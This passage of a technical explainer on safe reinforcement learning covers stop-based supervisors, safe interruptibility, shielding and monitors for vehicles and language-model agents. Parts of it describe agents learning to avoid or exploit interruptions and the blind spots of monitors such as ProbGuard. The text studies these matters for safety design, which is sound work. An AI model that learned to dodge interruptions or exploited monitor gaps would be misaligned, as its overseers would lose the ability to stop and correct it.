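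If the short route led through an intermediate state called Road, the supervisor would stop the robot there, before any collision. The short route would then be worth nothing, and the learner would take another. So the method prevents harm only where the learner has to pass through another unfamiliar state before the harmful one.

A support set can also be too permissive. The expert starts every run at Start, so a learner that never moves stays in the set. Ainsworth and colleagues suggest using a separate set for each time step, or ending the run when the learner visits a state more often than the expert did.

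### Handing over to a backup policy

SAILR, the method of Wagener and colleagues, hands control to a backup policy before a dangerous action takes place. Let Q(s, a) be the estimated discounted risk if the agent takes action a now and the backup policy μ acts from then on. Let Q(s, μ) be the estimate if the backup policy also chooses the current action. The supervisor intervenes if

Q(s, a) − Q(s, μ) > η,

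where η is a threshold. The learner then records a stop with a reward of −1.

Suppose there is no discounting and the delivery robot's backup policy is always to stop. Crossing adds a risk of 0.1, the short route adds 0.2, and the detour adds nothing because the backup policy would stop the robot in the aisle. The supervisor blocks both crossing and the short route when η = 0, but only the short route when η = 0.15.

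Measuring risk relative to the backup policy is useful in states where the backup policy is bound to fail. SAILR lets the learner try something else there, since nothing it does can be riskier than the backup. The backup policy therefore has to be safe only from the start state.

### Bounds on reward and risk

Two bounds describe the final policy after the supervisor has gone. Compared with any other policy π*, it satisfies

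loss of reward ≤ 2P/(1 − γ) + ε,
discounted risk ≤ Q(start, μ) + (σ + η)/(1 − γ) + ε.

P is the probability that the supervisor would stop π*, with less weight on later stops. The learning error ε is how far the policy falls short of the best policy in the problem with stops. σ accounts for risk estimates that are too low, and is zero if the estimates are exact or suitably cautious. During training, while the supervisor is on, the risk bound holds without ε, whatever the learner proposes.

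At γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1 add up to at most 100. If the supervisor would stop the best policy with probability 0.01, the loss is at most 2 × 0.01/0.01 = 2, plus the learning error. The proof gives 1.01 instead of 2, because a stop loses at most 100 in future reward and adds a penalty of 1. Wagener and colleagues round this up to get a simpler formula.

The risk bound is harder to make useful. A learning error of 0.5 is only half a per cent of the maximum reward, but it adds 50 percentage points to the bound on the chance of a violation. A larger penalty reduces this effect. If a stop has a reward of −10, the same learning error adds only 5 percentage points, while the limit on the loss of reward rises only from 1.01 to 1.1, plus the learning error in both cases. But in practice, very large penalties can make learning unstable.

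The threshold η also matters, because the learner can use it again at every step, like the allowance of the additive shield. At γ = 0.99, even η = 0.001 can add 0.1 to the risk. In one experiment, Wagener and colleagues estimated the risk with a neural network and set η to 0.08. The bound on the extra risk is then 8, which has no effect because a probability cannot exceed 1.

### When the best learner is never stopped

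Wagener and colleagues also prove that, under three conditions, the supervisor never has to stop an optimal learner:

- Wherever the supervisor blocks an action, the learner has another action that the supervisor allows.
- The reward for a stop is negative.
- No other reward is negative.

If a policy sometimes chose a blocked action, we could replace that choice with an allowed one. The new policy would avoid the penalty and could go on to earn more, so the original policy wasn't optimal.

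SAILR's rule meets the first condition if η is at least zero and the backup policy uses only actions available to the learner. The learner's action with the lowest estimated risk can't be riskier than the backup policy's choice, so the supervisor allows it.

An external kill switch can break this condition. Suppose the delivery robot can stop itself at Start but not in the aisle. Its only action in the aisle is to cross, and the supervisor stops it from doing so. The detour is worth 7 − 0.3 × 1 = 6.7 and stopping at Start is worth 0, so an optimal learner takes the detour, and the supervisor has to stop it three times in ten. Without the supervisor, it would cross, with a risk of 0.03. A penalty above 23.3 would keep the robot from taking the detour, but it would then stay at Start and deliver nothing.

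With discounting, no fixed penalty is large enough to deter violations in every problem. Wagener and colleagues describe an agent that can get an immediate reward of 1 by entering a path that leads to an unavoidable stop. If the stop comes T steps later, the path is worth 1 + γᵀR, where R is the negative reward for the stop. At γ = 0.99 and R = −100, this value is positive once T reaches 459. The agent then takes the path, and without the supervisor it enters the violation state every time.

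### Violations with and without the supervisor

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on two simulated robots. The first, a moving point, earned reward for going fast round a circle of radius 5, but had to stay within 2.5 units of the centre line. The most rewarding path therefore led outside the permitted area. The backup policy braked the robot to a stop. The comparison included CPO and two methods that adjust a penalty during training, one of which also filters out actions that are unsafe according to a learned estimate.

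SAILR had far fewer violations during training than any of these methods. Its policies also earned more reward and were safer when run without the supervisor. These results are averages over ten training runs.

The second robot was HalfCheetah, which had to keep one part of its body at a height between 0.4 and 1. Wagener and colleagues compared two kinds of supervisor over eight training runs each. A simple one predicted the height after the next step and stopped the run if it would be outside this range. The robot had no violations during training, but it was consistently unsafe without the supervisor. This is probably because the robot could reach states where every action would trigger a stop, so the first condition for avoiding stops didn't hold.

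The other supervisor planned 16 steps ahead and intervened earlier, while the robot still had a safe alternative. Violations during training were orders of magnitude rarer than with the comparison methods. The final policies were safe without the supervisor and received about as much reward as CPO's. They learned to avoid stops with any non-zero penalty, whereas policies trained with the one-step supervisor needed a relatively large one.

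These results are better than those for Könighofer and colleagues' Snake agents without their shield. When an action was blocked in Snake, another replaced it and the game continued, while a SAILR learner whose action is blocked loses all the reward it could still have earned in that run. This may give the SAILR learner a stronger incentive to avoid blocked actions, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

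SAILR also depends on good risk estimates. In one test on the point robot, the supervisor's model used half the robot's true mass and counted only the boundary as dangerous. Violations accumulated during training, and the learned policies got worse in both reward and safety. When the supervisor instead treated the last half unit before the boundary as increasingly dangerous, there were far fewer violations and learning was stable again.

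### The reward for a stop can attract the agent

Being stopped can also give an agent a higher return than finishing its task. Suppose each step has a reward of −1, and the goal has a reward of 10 and is 12 steps away. Reaching the goal then gives a return of 10 − 12 = −2. If stopping has no penalty, it gives a return of 0, so the agent does best to stop at once. With SAILR's reward of −1 for a stop, the agent would still do better to propose a dangerous action deliberately and let the supervisor end the run. Walking to the goal is the better choice only if the reward for a stop is below −2.

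The attraction of stopping also depends on where the agent is. From nine steps away, the goal is worth 1, so the agent does better by continuing than by stopping without a penalty. A designer who tests the agent only near the goal could therefore miss the problem.

The guarantees of both methods require that no task reward is negative, so they don't cover this case. We can meet this requirement by adding 1 to every reward, including the zero rewards after the agent has reached the goal. In a run of 20 steps, reaching the goal is then worth 18 instead of −2. An emergency stop at the beginning, with no further reward, is worth 0, which corresponds to −20 on the original scale, so the agent now walks to the goal. A stop reward of zero can therefore be the best or the worst outcome, depending on the scale of the task rewards.

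### Learning without a bias from interruptions

Reducing the agent's reward when it is stopped can cause the opposite problem, in which the agent learns to avoid stops even when the supervisor has a good reason unrelated to its behaviour. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse or do the more valuable job of fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, a human sometimes shuts the robot down and carries it in. If the robot treats these interruptions as a normal result of going outside, it may learn to stay inside and sort boxes.

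"Safely Interruptible Agents" calls an agent safely interruptible if interruptions don't change the policy it eventually learns. In the limit, the agent should act as if there would be no further interruptions. The paper proves that Q-learning has this property under certain conditions. SARSA doesn't have it, but a small change is enough to add it.

The two algorithms differ in how they estimate the value of the next state s′:

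The Q-learning target is r + γ · max over actions a′ of Q(s′, a′), and the SARSA target is r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the agent actually takes.

In these formulas, Q is the estimated reward, not the risk. Suppose the short route is closed and the delivery robot can take the detour or a completely safe route worth 9. In half the runs that reach the aisle, a supervisor makes the robot stop instead of crossing. SARSA includes these stops in its estimate and values the detour at 7 + 0.3 × 0.5 × 9 = 8.35, so the robot learns to take the safe route. Q-learning uses the value of the best action in the aisle, which is still crossing, so it values the detour at 9.7 and the robot keeps taking it.

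For this to work, the robot has to record that it took the action "stop". If it instead recorded that it tried to cross and ended up in Halted, Q-learning would also value crossing at 4.5 and the detour at 8.35. Orseau and Armstrong therefore treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy, not as something the environment does in response to its action.

Their result for Q-learning also requires a finite MDP and continued exploration of every action in every state. The supervisor can interrupt more and more often, but not so often that this exploration ends. The result describes what the agent learns in the limit, so interruptions may still affect its behaviour early in training.

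SAILR does the reverse and deliberately records the stop as a consequence of the proposed action. That makes sense if the supervisor intervenes because the action is dangerous. But if the supervisor intervenes because of rain or a software update, the agent learns to avoid useful work. Safe interruptibility also has a drawback, because the Q-learning robot still prefers to cross the aisle and may have a collision whenever the supervisor isn't there.

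### Avoiding stops without doing the task

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studies agents that don't observe the task's reward and only know when a supervisor stops them. An earlier method called RLIF gives each stop a reward of −1 and everything else 0. In one test, the supervisor stopped a simulated lunar lander whenever it descended too fast near the ground. The agent trained with RLIF learned to avoid stops by staying away from the ground, so it never landed.

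The expected visits from the linear program help explain this. The expected number of stops is a weighted sum of the visits, and the policies that minimise it form a flat face of the set of possible visits. This face contains only the expert's behaviour if the supervisor stops every action that differs from the expert's, but it may contain a wide range of policies if the supervisor stops only one action in one state. Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative a supervisor is by the largest difference in true reward between two policies on this face.

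Suppose the supervisor always stops the delivery robot from crossing or taking the short route. The robot can then avoid forced stops by taking the detour and stopping in the aisle, for an expected reward of 7, or by stopping at Start, for a reward of 0. The forced stops don't help it choose between these policies. If the supervisor also objected to stopping at Start, only the detour would be left.

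Pronovost and colleagues' method, RIFT, starts from a prior policy, for example one trained to imitate an expert. At each step, it penalises departures from this policy, with a small weight ω. Suppose the robot's prior policy takes the short route with probability 0.5, takes the detour with probability 0.4 and stops with probability 0.1, and crosses half the time when in the aisle. As ω approaches zero, RIFT avoids every stop and takes the detour about 76 per cent of the time, earning an expected reward of 5.35. RLIF, which also favours random choices when stops don't distinguish between actions, takes the detour half the time and earns 3.5.

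If the optimisation is exact, RIFT's policy triggers fewer stops than the prior policy, with later stops given less weight, or equally few if the prior policy already had the minimum. This guarantee does not cover success at the task. The description of what happens as ω approaches zero also requires that some policy avoid all stops. Pronovost and colleagues prove that no fixed way of choosing among several stop-free policies is best for every reward, so RIFT relies on the prior policy for useful information about the task. When Pronovost and colleagues used a prior policy trained only to avoid stops, its success rate was nearly 50 per cent, and RIFT barely changed it.

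They also tested what happens when the supervisor reacts late or makes mistakes. The table gives the share of successful landings after training, with no supervisor present.

| Supervisor during training | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| stops on time | 62% | 99% |
| 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| misses 99% of the steps that call for a stop | 20% | 95% |
| stops about 90% of good runs for no reason | 67% | 91% |
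| stops about 99% of good runs for no reason | 59% | 61% |

RLIF's results varied widely between training runs, with margins of error of up to 25 percentage points, so small changes in them mean little. Unnecessary stops hurt RIFT more than missed ones because they end the run, and nothing that would have followed is observed. A missed stop only reduces the average penalty.

In another test, the supervisor also stopped descents that the expert would have made. RIFT learned to come down more slowly than the expert or the prior policy, and sometimes circled back for a second attempt. The supervisors in these experiments were programs, and a person might be less consistent about when to press the button.

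Ending the run at a stop can affect learning even if the stop itself has no reward. When Pronovost and colleagues set the stop reward to zero but treated each stop as the end of the run, the learner still began to avoid stops, and its success rate collapsed. The loss of all later reward had outweighed the incentive to stay close to the prior policy. RIFT therefore adds the estimated value of the next state to the stop's reward of −1, as if the run had continued.

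## When stopping takes time or does harm: vehicles and software agents

The stop actions considered so far take effect in one step and leave the agent in a harmless state. But a moving car needs time and space to stop, and it may still be in danger if it stops in a traffic lane.

### Braking distance

Suppose a vehicle drives along a line of cells towards a wall. At each step it can raise its speed by 1, keep it or lower it by 1, and it then moves as many cells as its new speed. If it brakes from speed 4, it moves 3 cells, then 2, then 1 before it stops, so it needs 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 free cells. In general, a vehicle at speed v needs v(v − 1)/2 free cells to stop.

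The state has to include the vehicle's speed, because position alone doesn't determine whether the vehicle is safe. With five free cells ahead, it can still stop from speed 3, which takes three cells, but not from speed 4. Backward elimination then finds the safe states, which are those with at least v(v − 1)/2 free cells ahead at speed v. From speed 4 with five free cells, even the hardest braking leads to a crash on the third move, so a check that looks only two moves ahead would not detect it.

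The vehicle also has to check before it accelerates. If it chooses a new speed w, it first moves w cells and must then still have room to brake, which takes w(w + 1)/2 free cells in all. At speed 3, the requirements are:

| Action | New speed | Free cells needed |
|---|---|---|
| brake | 2 | 3 |
| keep speed | 3 | 6 |
| accelerate | 4 | 10 |

With nine free cells, a shield must forbid acceleration, although the vehicle would still be five cells from the wall after the move. At speed 4 with exactly six free cells, braking is the only permitted action until the vehicle stands still, so the forced stop takes four actions.

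A vehicle with unreliable brakes needs more room to stop safely. Suppose each attempt to brake fails with probability 0.01 and leaves the speed unchanged. With six free cells at speed 4, a single failure causes a crash, so the risk is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9 per cent. With ten free cells, the vehicle can still stop in time after any single failure, and the risk falls below 0.1 per cent. But at a risk limit of zero, the vehicle could never set off, because the brakes might fail any number of times in a row.

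### Checking that the vehicle can still stop

A real car's position, speed and surroundings vary continuously, so we can't list all the safe states in advance. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, proposes checking only the state the agent is about to enter:

1. Simulate the action that the learned policy proposes.
2. From the resulting state, simulate a backup policy, such as braking, for up to N steps.
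3. If the backup policy reaches a safe resting state without a violation, carry out the proposed action. Otherwise, let the backup policy choose the action for this step.

A state is recoverable if the backup policy can bring the agent safely to rest from there. Provided the simulation is exact, an agent that starts in a recoverable state stays in one, because each next state either has just passed the check or lies on a backup path already known to be safe. The learned policy takes over again as soon as one of its proposals passes, so the agent doesn't have to stop completely.

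Each check takes about N simulated steps. If the computer runs out of time, the shield can treat the proposal as unsafe and brake, whereas Könighofer and colleagues' online shield needs a place where the robot can wait for the result. As in SAILR, the check depends on one particular backup policy, so the shield may block a safe action if the car could safely swerve but the backup policy only brakes.

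Staying at rest can require constant control. One of Bastani's examples is a cart with a pole balanced on it. The slightest disturbance topples a motionless upright pole, so the backup policy has one part that brings the cart and pole to rest and another that keeps correcting small errors afterwards. Bastani trained a policy to move the cart on runs of 200 steps and then used it on runs of 1,000, where almost none of the states it visited were safe. With the shield, every state it visited was safe, though the cart received less reward than it did under the unshielded policy on the original task.

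### Safe but stuck

A policy that only brakes can keep a robot safe without ever letting it finish its task. Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a simulated robot whose goal lay inside two rotating circular walls, one within the other, each with a small opening. They compared a backup policy that halted the robot with a planner that searched five steps ahead for a way to make progress. The planner considered only paths on which the robot could still halt safely at every step, and the robot halted if the search failed.

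The table gives averages over five training runs. The first robot could accelerate in any direction, while the second steered with two independently driven wheels.

| Robot | Backup | Interventions per episode | Total reward per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| any direction | halt | 239.8 | −0.9 |
| any direction | planner | 24.2 | 13.0 |
| two wheels | halt | 106.2 | 8.5 |
| two wheels | planner | 18.4 | 13.0 |

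With the halting policy, the first robot kept approaching the outer opening and the shield kept pushing it back. By the end of training, the robot couldn't get past the first wall in most runs. The shield often intervened more frequently as training went on, because the robot learned to head more directly for the goal. Three learning algorithms without a shield did even worse. They learned to stay away from both the walls and the goal, and their total reward was negative.

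The planner took an average of 0.4 seconds per step when the shield intervened, although Banerjee and colleagues say their code was unoptimised. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers more than 5 metres in that time. The method also needs an exact, deterministic model.

Li and Bastani (2019), in *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, allow for random disturbances by simulating the backup policy many times. They tested 50 scenarios with three random seeds in each of three environments and found no violations. In the hardest environment, where a car-like particle had to avoid obstacles, the probability of reaching the goal fell by about 20 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, 150 runs without a violation in each environment are still compatible with a risk of almost 2 per cent per run. The theoretical guarantee covers only one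 step at a time, since a large disturbance can occur at any step.

Bastani, Li and Xu (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Statistical Model Predictive Shielding*, limit the risk over a whole run by allowing a smaller error at each successive step, so that the errors add up to no more than a chosen total. The shield accepts an action only if every simulated run ends safely. For a total risk of 0.01 and 99 per cent confidence, their formula requires 837 simulated runs at the first step and about 23.5 million at the hundredth. They expect practical versions to allow the same error at every step instead, which limits only the risk per step.

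### An untrusted controller and a safety advisor

The backup policy doesn't have to bring the system to a stop. In *Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues (2021) combine three components. An unverified controller, which may be a neural network or software from another company, proposes each control input. A safety advisor supplies the input most likely to meet the safety requirement. A supervisor checks each proposal against its rules in light of the run so far, and uses the advisor's input if the proposal breaks them.

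Zhong and colleagues' running example is a car following another car. The state consists of the gap between the cars and both speeds. The leading car's speed changes randomly according to a normal distribution, which has no upper limit, so no controller can reduce the risk to zero. The architecture therefore guarantees a probability of staying safe. This guarantee holds however the unverified controller was trained. It also covers rules about the order of events, which Zhong and colleagues express as automata.

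The advisor's input is the safest one available, which may be to brake, hold speed or accelerate. But the advisor has to be computed in advance from a finite approximation of the system, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Zhong and colleagues reduce this computation by using a model with fewer variables, and include the approximation error in the guarantee.

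### When there is no safe place to stop

Model predictive shielding needs a safe resting state. Bastani and colleagues argue that most robots of interest have one, such as a car at rest or a quadcopter that has landed. Bastani's earlier paper also counts a hovering quadcopter as at rest, which is true only if the state leaves out the battery's charge.

An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air. It can circle only while it has fuel, so its safe resting state is on a runway. If it has fuel for 60 minutes and the nearest available runway is 40 minutes away, it can continue its task for at most 20 minutes before it has to turn back. Those 40 minutes play the same role as the six free cells in front of the wall. A real reserve would have to be larger, in case of headwinds or a closed runway.

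Whether a car can halt safely in a traffic lane also depends on the traffic behind it. Suppose the next vehicle is travelling at speed 4 with only five free cells between it and the stationary car. It can't stop in time, so it will hit the car. The model must include the speed and distance of the vehicle behind, as well as the obstacle ahead, to predict this collision. The backup policy might have to be to pull over to the side of the road, in which case an action is safe only if the car can still get there afterwards.

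Stopping in a dangerous place can be worse than carrying on. Suppose the delivery robot blocks the aisle when it halts, and each minute a vehicle hits it with probability 0.02 until someone removes it. The risk is 0.096 after five minutes and 0.114 after six, compared with 0.1 for crossing, so stopping is safer only if help arrives within about five minutes. At a risk limit of zero, neither crossing nor stopping in the aisle is acceptable, so we have to delete the detour as well. The robot can then only stop at Start, and the best safe value falls from 7 to 0.

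### Predicting violations from recorded runs

Software agents that use a language model to choose their actions are harder to simulate than cars. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the risk from recordings of the agent's earlier runs. One of its examples is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

The first step is to reduce each situation to the answers to a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for at least ten minutes. Three questions give at most eight abstract states, and an expert rules out impossible states and transitions. ProbGuard then counts how often each state followed each other state. In the example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on at the next step in 31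 of those cases, so the estimated probability of the stove being turned on is about 17 per cent.

For household tasks, ProbGuard adds 1 to the count of every possible transition, so a transition that never occurred doesn't get a probability of zero. For example, if a state appears ten times in the recordings and has three possible next states, a next state that never followed it gets a probability of 1/13, or about 8 per cent.

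The result is a Markov chain, which is like an MDP without a choice of actions. The transition probabilities already reflect the agent's usual behavior. A threshold shield computes the risk assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible after its next action. ProbGuard instead estimates the risk if the agent keeps behaving as it did in the recordings. An agent may therefore set off an alarm even if it could easily avoid the violation.

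ProbGuard intervenes when the estimated risk exceeds a threshold. It can end the run, alert a person, call a separate planner or add a warning to the language model's instructions. The warning includes the safety rule, the current state and the evidence for the prediction. After a warning, the language model still chooses the next action, so the warning may have no effect.

Wang and colleagues tested stopping and warning on simulated household tasks, using an agent based on the language model GPT-4o-mini. They recorded 30 runs of each task to build the Markov chains. The last column, calculated from their results, compares the fall in completed tasks with the fall in unsafe runs.

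| Intervention | Risk threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed | Completions lost per violation prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 40.63% | 59.38% | – |
| stop | 0.1 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 1.29 |
| stop | 0.3 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 1.10 |
| stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 0.95 |
| stop | 0.7 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 0.91 |
| warn | 0.1 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 0.44 |

The strictest threshold prevented almost 94 per cent of the violations, but it also prevented most of the useful work. Refusing tasks at random would lose 59.38/40.63 = 1.46 completions for each violation prevented, so stopping at this threshold was only slightly more selective than chance. Warnings worked much better, preventing about 65 per cent of the violations and preserving about 80 per cent of the completed tasks, presumably because a warned agent can still finish the task more safely.

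For vehicles, Wang and colleagues measured how early ProbGuard predicted a violation, but not how many violations an intervention would have prevented. They used Apollo, a driving system with no language model, in seven simulated scenarios that ended in a traffic offence or a collision. They also measured false alarms in scenarios that ended safely.

| Risk threshold | Shortest warning | Longest warning | False alarms |
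|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.01 s | 15.84 s | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 s | 23.02 s | 75% |
| 0.3 | 0.77 s | 38.66 s | 100% |

The longest warnings are not very useful, because at that threshold ProbGuard also raised the alarm on every safe drive. At the only threshold without false alarms, it predicted one collision 12.57 seconds ahead and the other 0.34 seconds ahead. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour needs about 2 seconds to stop if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared, so the 0.34-second warning would have come too late. The calculation took about 0.1 seconds.

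### What the estimate misses

The yes-or-no questions can leave out important information, as position without speed did for the vehicle. In the stove example, the robot is in the same abstract state whether it left the kitchen one minute ago or nine. Suppose the recordings contain 100 absences, of which 20 lasted at least nine minutes and 14 lasted more than ten. The Markov chain gives a risk of 0.14 throughout the absence, but after nine minutes the risk is 14/20 = 0.7. With a threshold of 0.5, ProbGuard would never intervene before the violation. Adding questions about elapsed time would help, but it would also increase the number of states and the amount of data needed.

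Thirty runs are few, even if the questions are well chosen, because a problem that occurs in 5 per cent of runs has a 21 per cent chance of not appearing in any of them. Wang and colleagues calculate that estimating the risk to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence takes between 185 and 1,016 runs for the vehicles and between 530 and about 100,000 for the household tasks. For the vehicles, they used raw frequencies, so ProbGuard treats any transition that never occurred as impossible. The robust shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues allows for such sampling errors by using the worst case within confidence intervals, but ProbGuard uses a single estimate.

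ProbGuard doesn't update the chain while it is monitoring, so its risk estimates can be wrong if the agent's behaviour changes, however many recordings of the old behaviour it has. Suppose the recorded robot usually came back to the stove, but the robot no longer does so with a new version of its language model. The estimated risk stays the same. New kinds of task, or instructions designed to mislead the agent, could cause the same problem. Even a successful warning changes the agent's behaviour, so later estimates in that run describe an agent that hasn't been warned.

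Alshiekh and colleagues' shield doesn't have this weakness, because its model describes what the environment can do and leaves the agent's choices open. But it may be impossible to adequately model the environment of a language-model agent with internet access.

### Half-finished software tasks

Ending the run can also cause the violation that the monitor predicted. If ProbGuard halts the household robot outside the kitchen while the stove is on, the robot can't go back to turn it off, and it breaks the ten-minute rule unless somebody else turns it off. A measurement that ended with the run would count this as a safe stop.

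Software tasks often pass through states where stopping does harm. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that looks up a customer, pays a refund and then fails to send the confirmation email. The agent could send a text message instead, but the paper warns that LangGraph, a framework for building agents, may silently drop the remaining steps, so the customer receives the money without an explanation.

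The consequences are worse if an agent is moving money between two accounts. It can stop without harm before it withdraws the money from the first account, but if it stops between the withdrawal and the deposit, the money is missing. We therefore need separate halted states for these two cases, and the second is a violation. Suppose the deposit fails with probability 0.02, and an attempt to return the money then fails with probability 0.01. If the agent continues after the withdrawal, the money ends up missing with probability 0.0002, while stopping at that point leaves it missing every time. As with acceleration, the agent should check before the first step that it can finish or reverse the transfer.

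A stop command may not take effect at once either. *Airlock* (2026) compares the controls in several agent frameworks. A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, doesn't guarantee that an attempt to cancel a task will succeed. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, can cancel some tools only when they next pause to wait for a result, and it doesn't stop others at all. If an operator cancels a money transfer, it could therefore still go through.

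Restoring the agent to an earlier point doesn't necessarily restore the outside world. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), deleting steps from the agent's conversation history doesn't undo a file change or a request already sent to another computer. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a way to undo changes in only 27 of 435 works. Ways to undo external effects, such as payments and deletions, were even rarer.

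*Atomix* (2026) treats related actions as one transaction. It holds back effects that can wait, such as an email, until the whole group is ready. If the agent has to stop, Atomix discards the effects it held back and tries to reverse any that have already happened, for example by cancelling a booking. It also holds back irreversible actions until the transaction is complete, if someone has classified them correctly.

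The system *Cordon* (2026) also stages effects before releasing them. In 15 tests, it undid a failed transaction in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, or 2.9 per cent of the total recovery time. Most of the recovery time went into running the failed step and checking that the task could continue.

Staging lets the agent stop harmlessly as long as nothing has left the system. It can't do this throughout a task if a later step needs the result of an earlier one. For example, an agent that needs a payment receipt to order goods has to release the payment first. If it then stops before placing the order, somebody has to place it or recover the money.
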